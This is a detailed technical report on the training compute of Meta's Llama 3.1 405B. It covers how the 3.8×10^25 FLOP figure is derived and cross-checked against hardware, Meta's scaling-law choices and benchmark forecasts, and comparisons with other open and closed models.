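# The Training Compute of Llama 3.1 405B (3.8×10^25 FLOP) as a Reference Point

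## What Meta reported and how the figure is calculated

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The American technology company Meta released it on 23 July 2024 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), subject to the conditions in Meta's licence. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), described it as probably the largest and most capable openly available model in the world.

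*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical paper Meta released the same day, reports the model's training compute, which OpenAI and Google did not disclose for their rival models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (Meta writes "FLOPs". FLOP/s means operations per second and measures hardware speed.) Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8×10^25 FLOP, or 38 trillion trillion operations, almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2, the previous generation. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, lists Nemotron-4 340B, another very large open-weight model from that summer, at 1.8×10^25 FLOP in its *models over 1e25 flop*.

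The figure covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text at large scale. Post-training then tunes the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

Meta pre-trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 16,384 H100s, NVIDIA's main AI chip at the time. It chose a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, because it expected training to be more stable than with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. It chose 405 billion parameters because it estimated from small trial runs that this was about the compute-optimal size, which is the size that gives the lowest error when a fixed amount of compute is divided between parameters and tokens.

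### Where the 6 comes from

The 6ND rule approximates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. These two numbers are enough to reproduce Meta's figure.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the parameters are the entries in the matrices. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter per token. Generating text requires only this forward pass.

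Training also requires a backward pass. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and computes the loss, which measures the prediction error. It then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. This takes two calculations for each matrix. One finds how the loss depends on the matrix's entries, which is used to update them. The other finds how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, which is used to calculate the updates for the preceding layer. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so each takes another two operations per parameter per token. Adding these four operations to the two in the forward pass gives a total of six per parameter per token.

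*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the rule. Running D tokens through a matrix with P rows and M columns takes 2DPM operations in the forward pass and 4DPM in the backward pass. Since the matrix has PM parameters, the total is 6 × parameters × tokens, and the same holds for the sum over all the matrices in the model. The rule goes back to OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which used 6N operations per token as its estimate of training compute.

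For Llama 3.1 405B the sum is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI checks Meta's number with the same multiplication in its table *Compute-intensive models*. The multiplication also supports the "almost 50 times" figure, since it gives about 7.6×10^23 FLOP for the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens.

The 405 billion parameter count can be calculated from the dimensions Meta gives. The model has 126 layers, each with about 0.57 billion parameters for attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another) and 2.62 billion in three large feed-forward matrices. Two tables, which translate tokens into the model's internal representation and back, have 2.1 billion parameters each. The total is 405.8 billion, for which the rule gives 3.80×10^25. The second decimal matters little, but the match makes it fairly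 likely that Meta got its figure from this rule and not by measuring what the chips did.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters, the ones each token passes through. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection that has 501.3 billion total parameters but only 23.4 billion active ones, and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama, even though Beam has more total parameters and was trained on more tokens.

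### Checking the figure against the hardware

The total can also be calculated without parameter or token counts, by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and by the time they ran. *Transformer math*, a guide from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, sets the two methods equal to each other in a single equation. Meta published enough information to try both methods.

It reported these speeds for the different configurations of the run. The context length is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

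| Chips | Context length (tokens) | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

MFU, or model FLOP utilisation, is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token requires and divided by the peak. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s for BF16, the 16-bit number format on which Meta's percentages are based, so 400 trillion FLOP/s is about 40% MFU. Most of the remaining capacity is lost while chips wait for data from memory or results from other chips.

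At 400 trillion FLOP/s, 3.8×10^25 FLOP takes 9.5×10^10 chip-seconds, or about 26.4 million chip-hours. Spread over 16,384 chips, that is 67 days.

Meta's model card, the fact sheet that goes with the download, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a repackaged version of the model, reproduces the card, and the copy that Meta supplies through Microsoft's Azure catalogue has the same entry. (The 39.3 million hours that people sometimes quote also include the two smaller Llama 3.1 models.) If the GPUs had run at 400 trillion FLOP/s for all 30.84 million hours, the total would be 4.4×10^25 FLOP, 17% more than Meta reported.

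Most of the gap is downtime. All the chips work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart, and with 16,384 chips, failures are frequent. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, between eight and nine a day. It had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most often in the GPUs. Even so, it reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Counting only 90% of the hours on the model card lowers the total to 4.0×10^25 FLOP.

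That is still about 5% above the 6ND result, for several possible reasons. Meta's 400 trillion may be the speed when training ran smoothly, with a slightly lower average over the whole run. Reflection saw a similar gap with Beam. After a restart, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their usual MFU, and MFU averaged 18% over the run, compared with 21% when running steadily. The chips may also have performed more operations than 6ND counts, either because of attention or because they processed more than 15.6 trillion tokens. Finally, the model card defines its hours only as the total GPU time "required for training each model", which could include some post-training.

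We can't tell from the hardware figures which of these it was, but 5% is good agreement for this kind of check. The same calculation for Beam gives 3.6×10^24 FLOP, about 8% above the 6ND estimate for that model. It uses 6,144 chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s each, an average MFU of 18%, and 77% of 21.9 days spent on steps that Reflection kept.

Recomputation, which often complicates such comparisons, is mostly absent here. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and compute them again in the backward pass, so the hardware does more work than training strictly requires. Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens without doing this.

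### What the count leaves out

The 6ND rule counts only operations that involve a parameter. It leaves out the step in attention that multiplies tokens' representations with each other, because that step uses no parameters. The compute per token for this step grows with the context length.

How much it comes to depends on the convention. The usual formula for MFU, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes from Google's paper on its PaLM model, adds 12 × layers × model dimension × context length to the 6N for each token. For Llama 3.1 405B at its normal context length that is

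12 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192 = 2.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token,

against 2.43×10^12 for the 6N part, so about 8% extra. NVIDIA's own figure for one sequence of this model, 2.17×10^16 FLOP, is 9% above 6N. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues has an attention term half as large, which gives 4%. The lower number is closer to the work that the model needs, because a token attends only to the tokens before it, on average half of the window. Meta also blocked attention between different documents that happened to share a sequence, which cuts the cost further. With a similar mask, Reflection found that attention made up only about 2% of the operations in Beam's pre-training.

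Near the end of pre-training, Meta lengthened the context in six stages to 131,072 tokens (the "128K" in its documents). At that length, omitting attention from the estimate is no longer a small error. The sequences are 16 times as long as before the extension, so attention adds between 67% and 134% to the 6N part, before any saving from the document mask. How To Scale Your Model gives a rule of thumb that attention overtakes the rest of the arithmetic once the context is longer than eight times the model dimension, which for this model is exactly 131,072 tokens (8 × 16,384). Meta says it left long sequences until last because attention requires more compute as sequences get longer.

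This long-context stage used about 800 billion tokens, and it is unclear whether the 15.6 trillion includes them. Meta's overview describes short-context pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens "followed by" a stage that lengthens the context, which suggests that the 800 billion are additional. The more detailed account of the training recipe treats the long-context stage as part of pre-training, so 15.6 trillion could be the total. *The State of the Art Is Open*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, follows the first reading and puts the dataset at 16.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule then gives 4.0×10^25 FLOP, about 5% more than Meta's figure. This matches the hardware check but does not prove the first reading, because attention alone could account for the same 5%.

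Converting incoming tokens to vectors is a table lookup that involves no multiplication, so the table's 2.1 billion parameters should not really be in N. Removing them lowers the total by half a percent.

Meta does not report the compute used for post-training, but it can be roughly estimated. Post-training had six rounds, each with new data, and in each round Meta trained the model first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. The model card lists over 25 million synthetic examples, and the examples in Meta's fine-tuning data average 846 tokens. Training on 25 million such examples in all six rounds would take about 3×10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of pre-training. Producing synthetic data also takes compute, since Meta typically had the model write 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best. Generating thirty answers of average length for each of the 25 million examples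 would add about 2×10^23 FLOP. Scoring those answers took more compute, and Meta averaged models from several experiments at each step, so the real total could be a few times higher, though probably still only a few percent of pre-training compute.

That would be a bad assumption for a 2026 model. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, with roughly 10,500 chips of the same type. Post-training took about twice as much chip-time as pre-training.

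The figure also excludes trial runs. Those that Meta used to choose the model's size took between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, so even a hundred of the largest would add less than 3%. Whether any of this excluded compute should count is partly a legal question, because some laws place extra duties on developers above a certain amount of training compute, called a compute threshold, and have to define what counts toward it.

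This report's estimate of the total compute that went into Llama 3.1 405B, excluding the two smaller models, is between 3.9 and 4.6×10^25 FLOP. The low end assumes that the 15.6 trillion tokens include the long-context stage, that attention added about 2%, and that post-training took little compute. The high end assumes that every chip-hour on the model card ran at 400 trillion FLOP/s with no time lost, which is surely an overestimate, and adds 0.2×10^25 for post-training and trial runs. The most likely total seems to be about 4.1 or 4.2×10^25, roughly a tenth more than Meta reported.

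## How the budget set the model's size, and how well small runs predicted the result

With a budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, Meta could have trained a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. By the 6ND rule, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. A run of this size is too expensive to repeat, so Meta chose the model size and token count in advance, using runs that each took at most 1/3,800 as much compute. It used the same small runs to forecast the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

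### From small runs to 402 billion parameters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta picked ten compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and trained models of several sizes at each, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters overall. The budget and the model's size together determine the number of training tokens. With 10^22 FLOP, for example, a model with 16 billion parameters can be trained on about 104 billion tokens, and one with 4 billion parameters on about 417 billion. The larger model gets too little text for its size, and the smaller one has too few parameters to make good use of its text.

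Meta then measured each model's loss on text it had kept out of training. Plotted against the number of tokens, the losses at any one budget form a valley. Meta fitted a parabola to each valley and took the lowest point as the compute-optimal model for that budget. Through these points it fitted a power law:

D = A × C^α

where C is the compute budget and D is the best number of tokens. If α is 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate as budgets rise. If it is higher, tokens should grow faster. Meta's text gives α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, and says that extrapolating to 3.8×10^25 FLOP suggests 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

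Meta settled on 405 billion parameters because the valleys became flatter as the budget grew, so a small departure from the minimum would hardly affect the loss. The formula for loss in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind study usually called Chinchilla after the model it produced, shows why:

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The second term falls as parameters increase, and the third falls as tokens increase. The split between parameters and tokens affects only these two terms. Both shrink as the budget grows, so a bad split adds less to the loss at larger budgets.

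The step from 402 to 405 billion is less than 1% and would have been harmless even on a much steeper curve. The freedom to adjust the size probably helped Meta fit the model onto its chips. Meta assigned eight layers to each of 16 groups of chips, then removed one layer each from the first and last groups, which also handle the model's input and output, leaving 126 layers.

### The printed formula gives a different answer

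Meta's printed coefficients, 0.53 and 0.29, give about 10.5 trillion tokens when put into the formula, not 16.55 trillion. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even the largest values that round to those coefficients give only about 14.3 trillion. With 10.5 trillion tokens, the same compute budget could train a model of about 605 billion parameters, about 50% larger than the one Meta trained.

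The legend of Meta's chart of the fit has α = 0.537 and A = 0.299, which seems to explain the difference. These values give 16.3 trillion tokens, and 16.55 trillion is within their rounding error. Someone seems to have cut off the third decimal when writing the text. Because 3.8×10^25 is so large, adding 0.007 to the exponent multiplies the answer by 1.5. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, read the data points off Meta's chart of the valleys, repeated the fit and got 0.5368, which supports 0.537.

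A smaller mismatch remains, because 6 × 402 billion × 16.55 trillion is 3.99×10^25 FLOP, 5% over the stated budget. With 16.55 trillion tokens, a budget of exactly 3.8×10^25 FLOP allows only 383 billion parameters. Meta doesn't explain the difference, and nobody else seems to have published an explanation. One guess is that Meta planned for a budget closer to 4.0×10^25 FLOP. That would match the actual run if its long-context tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion, though the match could be a coincidence.

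### Why Meta used twice as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla

Meta's extrapolation implies 41 training tokens per parameter, and Meta trained the final model on 39 per parameter. The usual rule of thumb, from the Chinchilla study, is about 20. For a budget of 3.43×10^25 FLOP, close to Meta's, that study projected 520 billion parameters and 11.0 trillion tokens, or 21 tokens per parameter. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang et al., 2025) still treats 20 as compute-optimal and cites replications that found similar values.

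The two studies' results differ much less for small models. With the longer coefficients, Meta's formula gives about 13 tokens per parameter at its smallest trial budget and 23 at its largest. An α of 0.537 raises this ratio by about 19% with every tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches 40 only when the formula is extrapolated beyond the trial budgets. DeepMind used the same parabola method as one of its three approaches and got a token exponent of 0.51, which keeps the ratio almost constant. Its 10th-to-90th percentile range was 0.483 to 0.529, so Meta's value is just above it.

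Another of DeepMind's approaches, fitting the loss formula directly to all the runs, did give 0.54. But *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found problems with that estimate, and the corrected version agrees with the other two approaches.

Some of the disagreement could come from the training data. Czech and colleagues collected published exponents, including three that the Chinese lab DeepSeek obtained with the parabola method. The token exponent was 0.550 on an early version of DeepSeek's dataset, 0.476 on a later version and 0.422 on the public dataset OpenWebText2. Meta's mix was about a quarter mathematical and reasoning text and 17% code, so we have no strong reason to expect DeepMind's ratio to apply to it.

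The parabola method is also suspect. Czech and colleagues fitted the loss formula to all of Meta's points at once and found that the parabolas had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. They trace most of the error to the design of the trial runs. At some budgets, the models Meta tested were not centred on the lowest point of the loss curve, and the offset changed from one budget to the next, which can tilt the fitted line. After they removed off-centre points and budgets where the curve was too flat to show a clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed.

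The table compares the resulting splits. The parameter count in the third row comes from the 6ND rule, and the fourth row is a rough conversion of the 60% figure.

| Basis | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's extrapolation | 402 billion | 16.55 trillion | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B as trained | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Meta's printed coefficients | 605 billion | 10.5 trillion | 17 |
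| Refit by Czech and colleagues | just over 600 billion | about 10 trillion | about 17 |
| Chinchilla, at 3.43×10^25 FLOP | 520 billion | 11.0 trillion | 21 |

(The third and fourth rows agree only by coincidence.)

If the refit is right, Meta's model was about a third too small for its budget, but Czech and colleagues put the cost at only 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. This small penalty supports Meta's point about flat curves better than the step from 402 to 405 billion parameters does. Meta might have chosen a size near 405 billion anyway, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The refit is limited because it uses points read off a chart, depends on the loss formula being correct, and extrapolates just as far as Meta did. Settling the question would take a second full-scale training run.

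### Forecasting a benchmark score

Predicting loss is easier than predicting what a model can do. Small models score close to chance on a hard multiple-choice test, so their accuracy shows little trend to extrapolate. The probability they assign to the correct answer can still improve steadily, and Meta based its forecast on that probability.

Meta started with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer's text. It divided this by the answer's length in characters and reversed the sign, so that lower is better. It then fitted a straight line relating this measure to the logarithm of training compute, using only its compute-optimal trial models.

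Meta then related the measure to accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance, climbs, and levels off near the top. The trial models were too weak to show the upper part of the curve, so Meta added the Llama 2 models. To forecast accuracy, Meta read the measure's value off the line at 3.8×10^25 FLOP and used the sigmoid to convert it to accuracy.

Meta published the result for one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. It says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final model's performance, and shows this on a chart without giving the numbers. It also says the forecast extrapolates over four orders of magnitude, but the final model used 3,800 times the compute of the largest trial run, or about 3.6 orders. The gap exceeds four orders only when measured from the second-largest budget, 3×10^21 FLOP, or a smaller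 one.

The result is good evidence that the log-likelihood of correct answers kept improving along roughly the same line over a 3,800-fold increase in compute. It is much weaker evidence that accuracy is predictable, because ARC Challenge was nearly saturated. After post-training, the 405B model scored 96.9% and the 70B model, with about a sixth of the pre-training compute, scored 94.8%. If the gap was similar before post-training, a forecast that misjudged the effective compute by a factor of six would have missed by only about two points. The sigmoid was also extrapolated less far than the line, since the largest Llama 2 model had already used a fiftieth of the compute. Meta applied the method to other benchmarks but showed the result only for this one.

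### Later tests of benchmark prediction

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of Meta's approach in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used a similar two-step method to predict the scores of two much larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

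The forecasts for both models were within two percentage points on four of eight benchmarks, and the average error over all eight was about four points. Predicting accuracy directly from parameters and tokens in one step gave average errors above 30 points, so Meta's decision to use two steps looks sound.

However, the forecasts for ARC Challenge were the worst of the eight. They were about 17% too low in relative terms for both models, even though the larger model used only about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark fluctuated a lot between nearby points in training, which makes any fitted curve less reliable. When they replaced the log-likelihood of correct answers with the loss on general web text, the error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 1.4%, but the forecast for HellaSwag got worse. Meta's successful forecast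 on ARC Challenge may therefore be partly due to luck or to the benchmark's ceiling.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often such predictions should work. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over part or all of the range. The details of the experiment also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models showed a clean trend and another's showed an irregular one.

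The 39% does not measure how reliable Meta's method is, because Lourie and colleagues tested for a linear relationship after a simple transformation of the loss and counted S-shaped improvement among the hard cases. Meta assumed an S-shape and had the Llama 2 models to help locate its upper part. The result from Lourie and colleagues still makes it risky to generalise from a single benchmark that Meta chose to publish.

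Meta's use of Llama 2 models in fitting the sigmoid is also a problem, because they had different training data and a different tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small runs can predict, reports that pre-training loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the training data stays the same. Meta probably reduced the problem by measuring the log-likelihood per character of the benchmark's own answers, but it published nothing that shows by how much.

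Newer work is more encouraging about prediction under favourable conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when developers keep the training setup fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56% for S-shaped laws across 66 tasks, and 1.99% for a neural network trained to make the forecasts. But that network also uses accuracy observed earlier in training, which Meta could not have had before starting its run.

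Many current benchmarks require long worked solutions, which may have no single correct text whose probability one can measure. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that methods based on task-specific loss need a closed set of answers. Without one, forecasters have to work from accuracy itself, which can be zero for every small model.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how badly that can go. They used Delphi, a series of open-weight models trained with between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, and tried to predict the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 25.9% of them. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP came out 12 points too low, although it had to extrapolate only tenfold. Up to 10^22 FLOP, which was also the size of Meta's largest trial run, the Delphi models'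 scores had been barely distinguishable from noise.

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by giving the models part of the solution, or by letting a stronger model influence their choice of words. Small models then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. They fit one curve relating accuracy to both compute and help, then use it to predict accuracy without help. Using only models of up to 10^20 FLOP, they came within three points of the GSM8K score. Over several model families and three benchmarks, their median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard methods. They deliberately left out cases where every model already scored above zero, so the 21 points describe standard methods at their worst. Those methods also fit accuracy directly to scale, without Meta's intermediate step.

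## How Epoch AI records the run and what comparisons with it show

Few developers of leading models publish their training compute, so most comparisons with Llama 3.1 405B depend on an outsider's estimate of the other model's compute. The usual source is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, which goes back to 1950 and lists training compute, parameters, data, hardware and cost.

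### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI records the developer's figure for training compute if there is one. Otherwise, it calculates a figure from the parameters and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If the developer has published neither set of details, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. Most entries have a confidence rating, such as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative".

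The Llama 3.1 405B entry in *Compute-intensive models* is about as reliable as such entries get. It has the note "Stated in paper" and the rating "Confident".

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without stating its training compute or the details needed to calculate it. The same table lists an estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25. The estimate is based partly on secondhand reports of the number of training tokens, which OpenAI never confirmed. The table rates the estimate "Speculative", although Epoch AI had raised the rating to "Likely" by May 2026 without changing the number. On the central estimate, Llama 3.1 405B used 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, but the top of the interval is above Meta's figure, so we can't be sure that Llama used more.

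Even "Confident" estimates can change a lot. Epoch AI gave that rating to its estimate of 4.6×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The estimate relied on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's comparisons of its models. By October 2025, Epoch AI had lowered it to 3.5×10^26 FLOP. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved, the two estimates correspond to 134 and 101 days of training, so misjudging the length of the run by a month would be enough to explain the revision.

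Estimates from benchmark scores are weaker still. *Compute-intensive models* gives 3.81×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o, almost exactly Llama's figure. The two models have very similar scores, so the method would probably give similar estimates whatever compute GPT-4o actually used. If OpenAI trained more efficiently than Meta, or trained a small model for unusually long, the estimate could be far off. Later tables from Epoch AI leave GPT-4o's compute blank.

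### How a disclosed run helps with closed models

Anyone estimating compute from benchmark scores needs models with public compute figures to learn how the two are related. Hardware-based estimates depend on an assumed speed per chip, and Meta's 38–43% MFU is a useful guide for large H100 runs.

Llama's run can also serve as a unit for measuring other models' training compute. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates this compute for closed models. Nesov's figures imply that GPT-4o took about 1.8×10^26 FLOP, nearly five times Llama's compute. For Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, Nesov guesses 1.3×10^27 FLOP, or 34 times Llama's.

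The GPT-4o figure is almost five times the one that Epoch AI got from benchmark scores. Nesov starts from the compute that was probably available at the time and thinks GPT-4o was much smaller than the compute-optimal size. That would explain how it could use far more training compute than Llama without scoring much better. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the actual figure, so it's hard to say which estimate is closer.

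### The run on the trend in training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth from the central estimate of GPT-4's compute would give about 1.9×10^26 FLOP by then, five times what Meta used. So the largest open-weight run at the time was well below the trend, unless GPT-4 was far above it.

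Closed models soon moved further ahead in training compute. Seven months after Llama 3.1, Grok 3 used about nine times as much. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5×10^26 FLOP, 13 times Llama's figure, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in 2026. Extending the trend from Llama's figure gives about 9.5×10^26 FLOP by July 2026. Nesov's guess for Mythos 5 is somewhat above that, which suggests that the trend continued after companies stopped giving enough detail for outsiders to follow it.

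### Is it still the largest open-weight run?

As of early December 2026, no open-weight model seems to have a larger known training run. The table lists the largest known runs from several developers. The figures for Mistral and NVIDIA come from *Compute-intensive models*, and the rest come from Epoch AI's newer tables.

| Model | Weights released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
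| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 100% |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2025 | 3.0×10^25 | 78% |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | July 2024 | 2.1×10^25 | 56% |
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | June 2024 | 1.8×10^25 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7×10^24 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 15% |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4×10^24 | 12% |

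Developers trained all of the top four in 2024 or earlier, although xAI released Grok 2's weights a year late.

Grok 2's training compute is close enough to Llama's that uncertainty in the estimates could change which is larger. xAI has said that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. If Grok 2 had used as much as Llama, Grok 3 would have needed about 5.7×10^26 FLOP. That is well above both of Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3, so Grok 2 probably used less compute than Llama.

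Grok 3 would easily take first place if xAI released its weights. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Musk promised to release them in about six months. According to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), he repeated the promise in February 2026. There is no sign that xAI has released them.

The most serious candidate among models already released is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Moonshot does not seem to have said how many tokens it used to train the model. To reach 3.8×10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, K3 would have needed about 61 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's figures imply about 30 trillion for Kimi K2.5 and 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With 33 trillion tokens, K3's pre-training would come to 2.1×10^25 FLOP, a little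 over half of Llama's total. Post-training could bring K3 much closer to that total, or even past it. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which there seems to be no compute figure either.

Other recent releases look less likely to have matched Llama's training compute. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Z.ai's GLM-5, but it would need almost nine times as much compute as GLM-4.7 to match Llama. Epoch AI also has no entry for NVIDIA's newer Nemotron models. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 55 billion active parameters and would need about 115 trillion training tokens to match Llama. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B took slightly more total compute than the original, but Epoch AI doesn't count them as separate models.

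Moonshot sees the lack of larger runs as a problem. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open-weight developers have made fast progress with reinforcement learning and with giving models more compute when they answer, but have barely scaled up pre-training. Moonshot expects the gap to the best closed models to widen if that continues.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

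To compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's capability. It treats each benchmark result as

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Fitting all the results together gives every model a value of C on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

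Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model a score of 128. When the model was released, that score ranked second among 67 models, level with GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model now shares 169th place among 248, and the top score is 173. It trails the record by much more on some tests than on others. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, its 85% is still close to the record of 88%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 8%, and the record is 93%.

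In November 2024, Epoch AI reported that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Llama still ranked second because closed models had improved rather little in the meantime. On the ECI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126, only two points below GPT-4o. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) uses a different index and puts Llama only 71 days behind the closed frontier at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o exactly 71 days before Llama's launch, on 13 May 2024.

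Later estimates average over many releases. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models typically trailed the leading model by three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better.

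This test is lenient on open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a higher central score would raise the estimated lag to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models.

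The lag also depends on the skill. The summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier in general capability on 3 December 2026. By that measure, the best open-weight model was about as close to the frontier as Llama had been, even though the leading closed runs had probably grown far larger than any known open-weight run.

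### DeepSeek-V3: a higher score with a tenth of the compute

Five months after Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same training compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, which is 9% of Llama 3.1 405B's. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with 132 to Llama's 128 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table.

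| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 39 | 400 |
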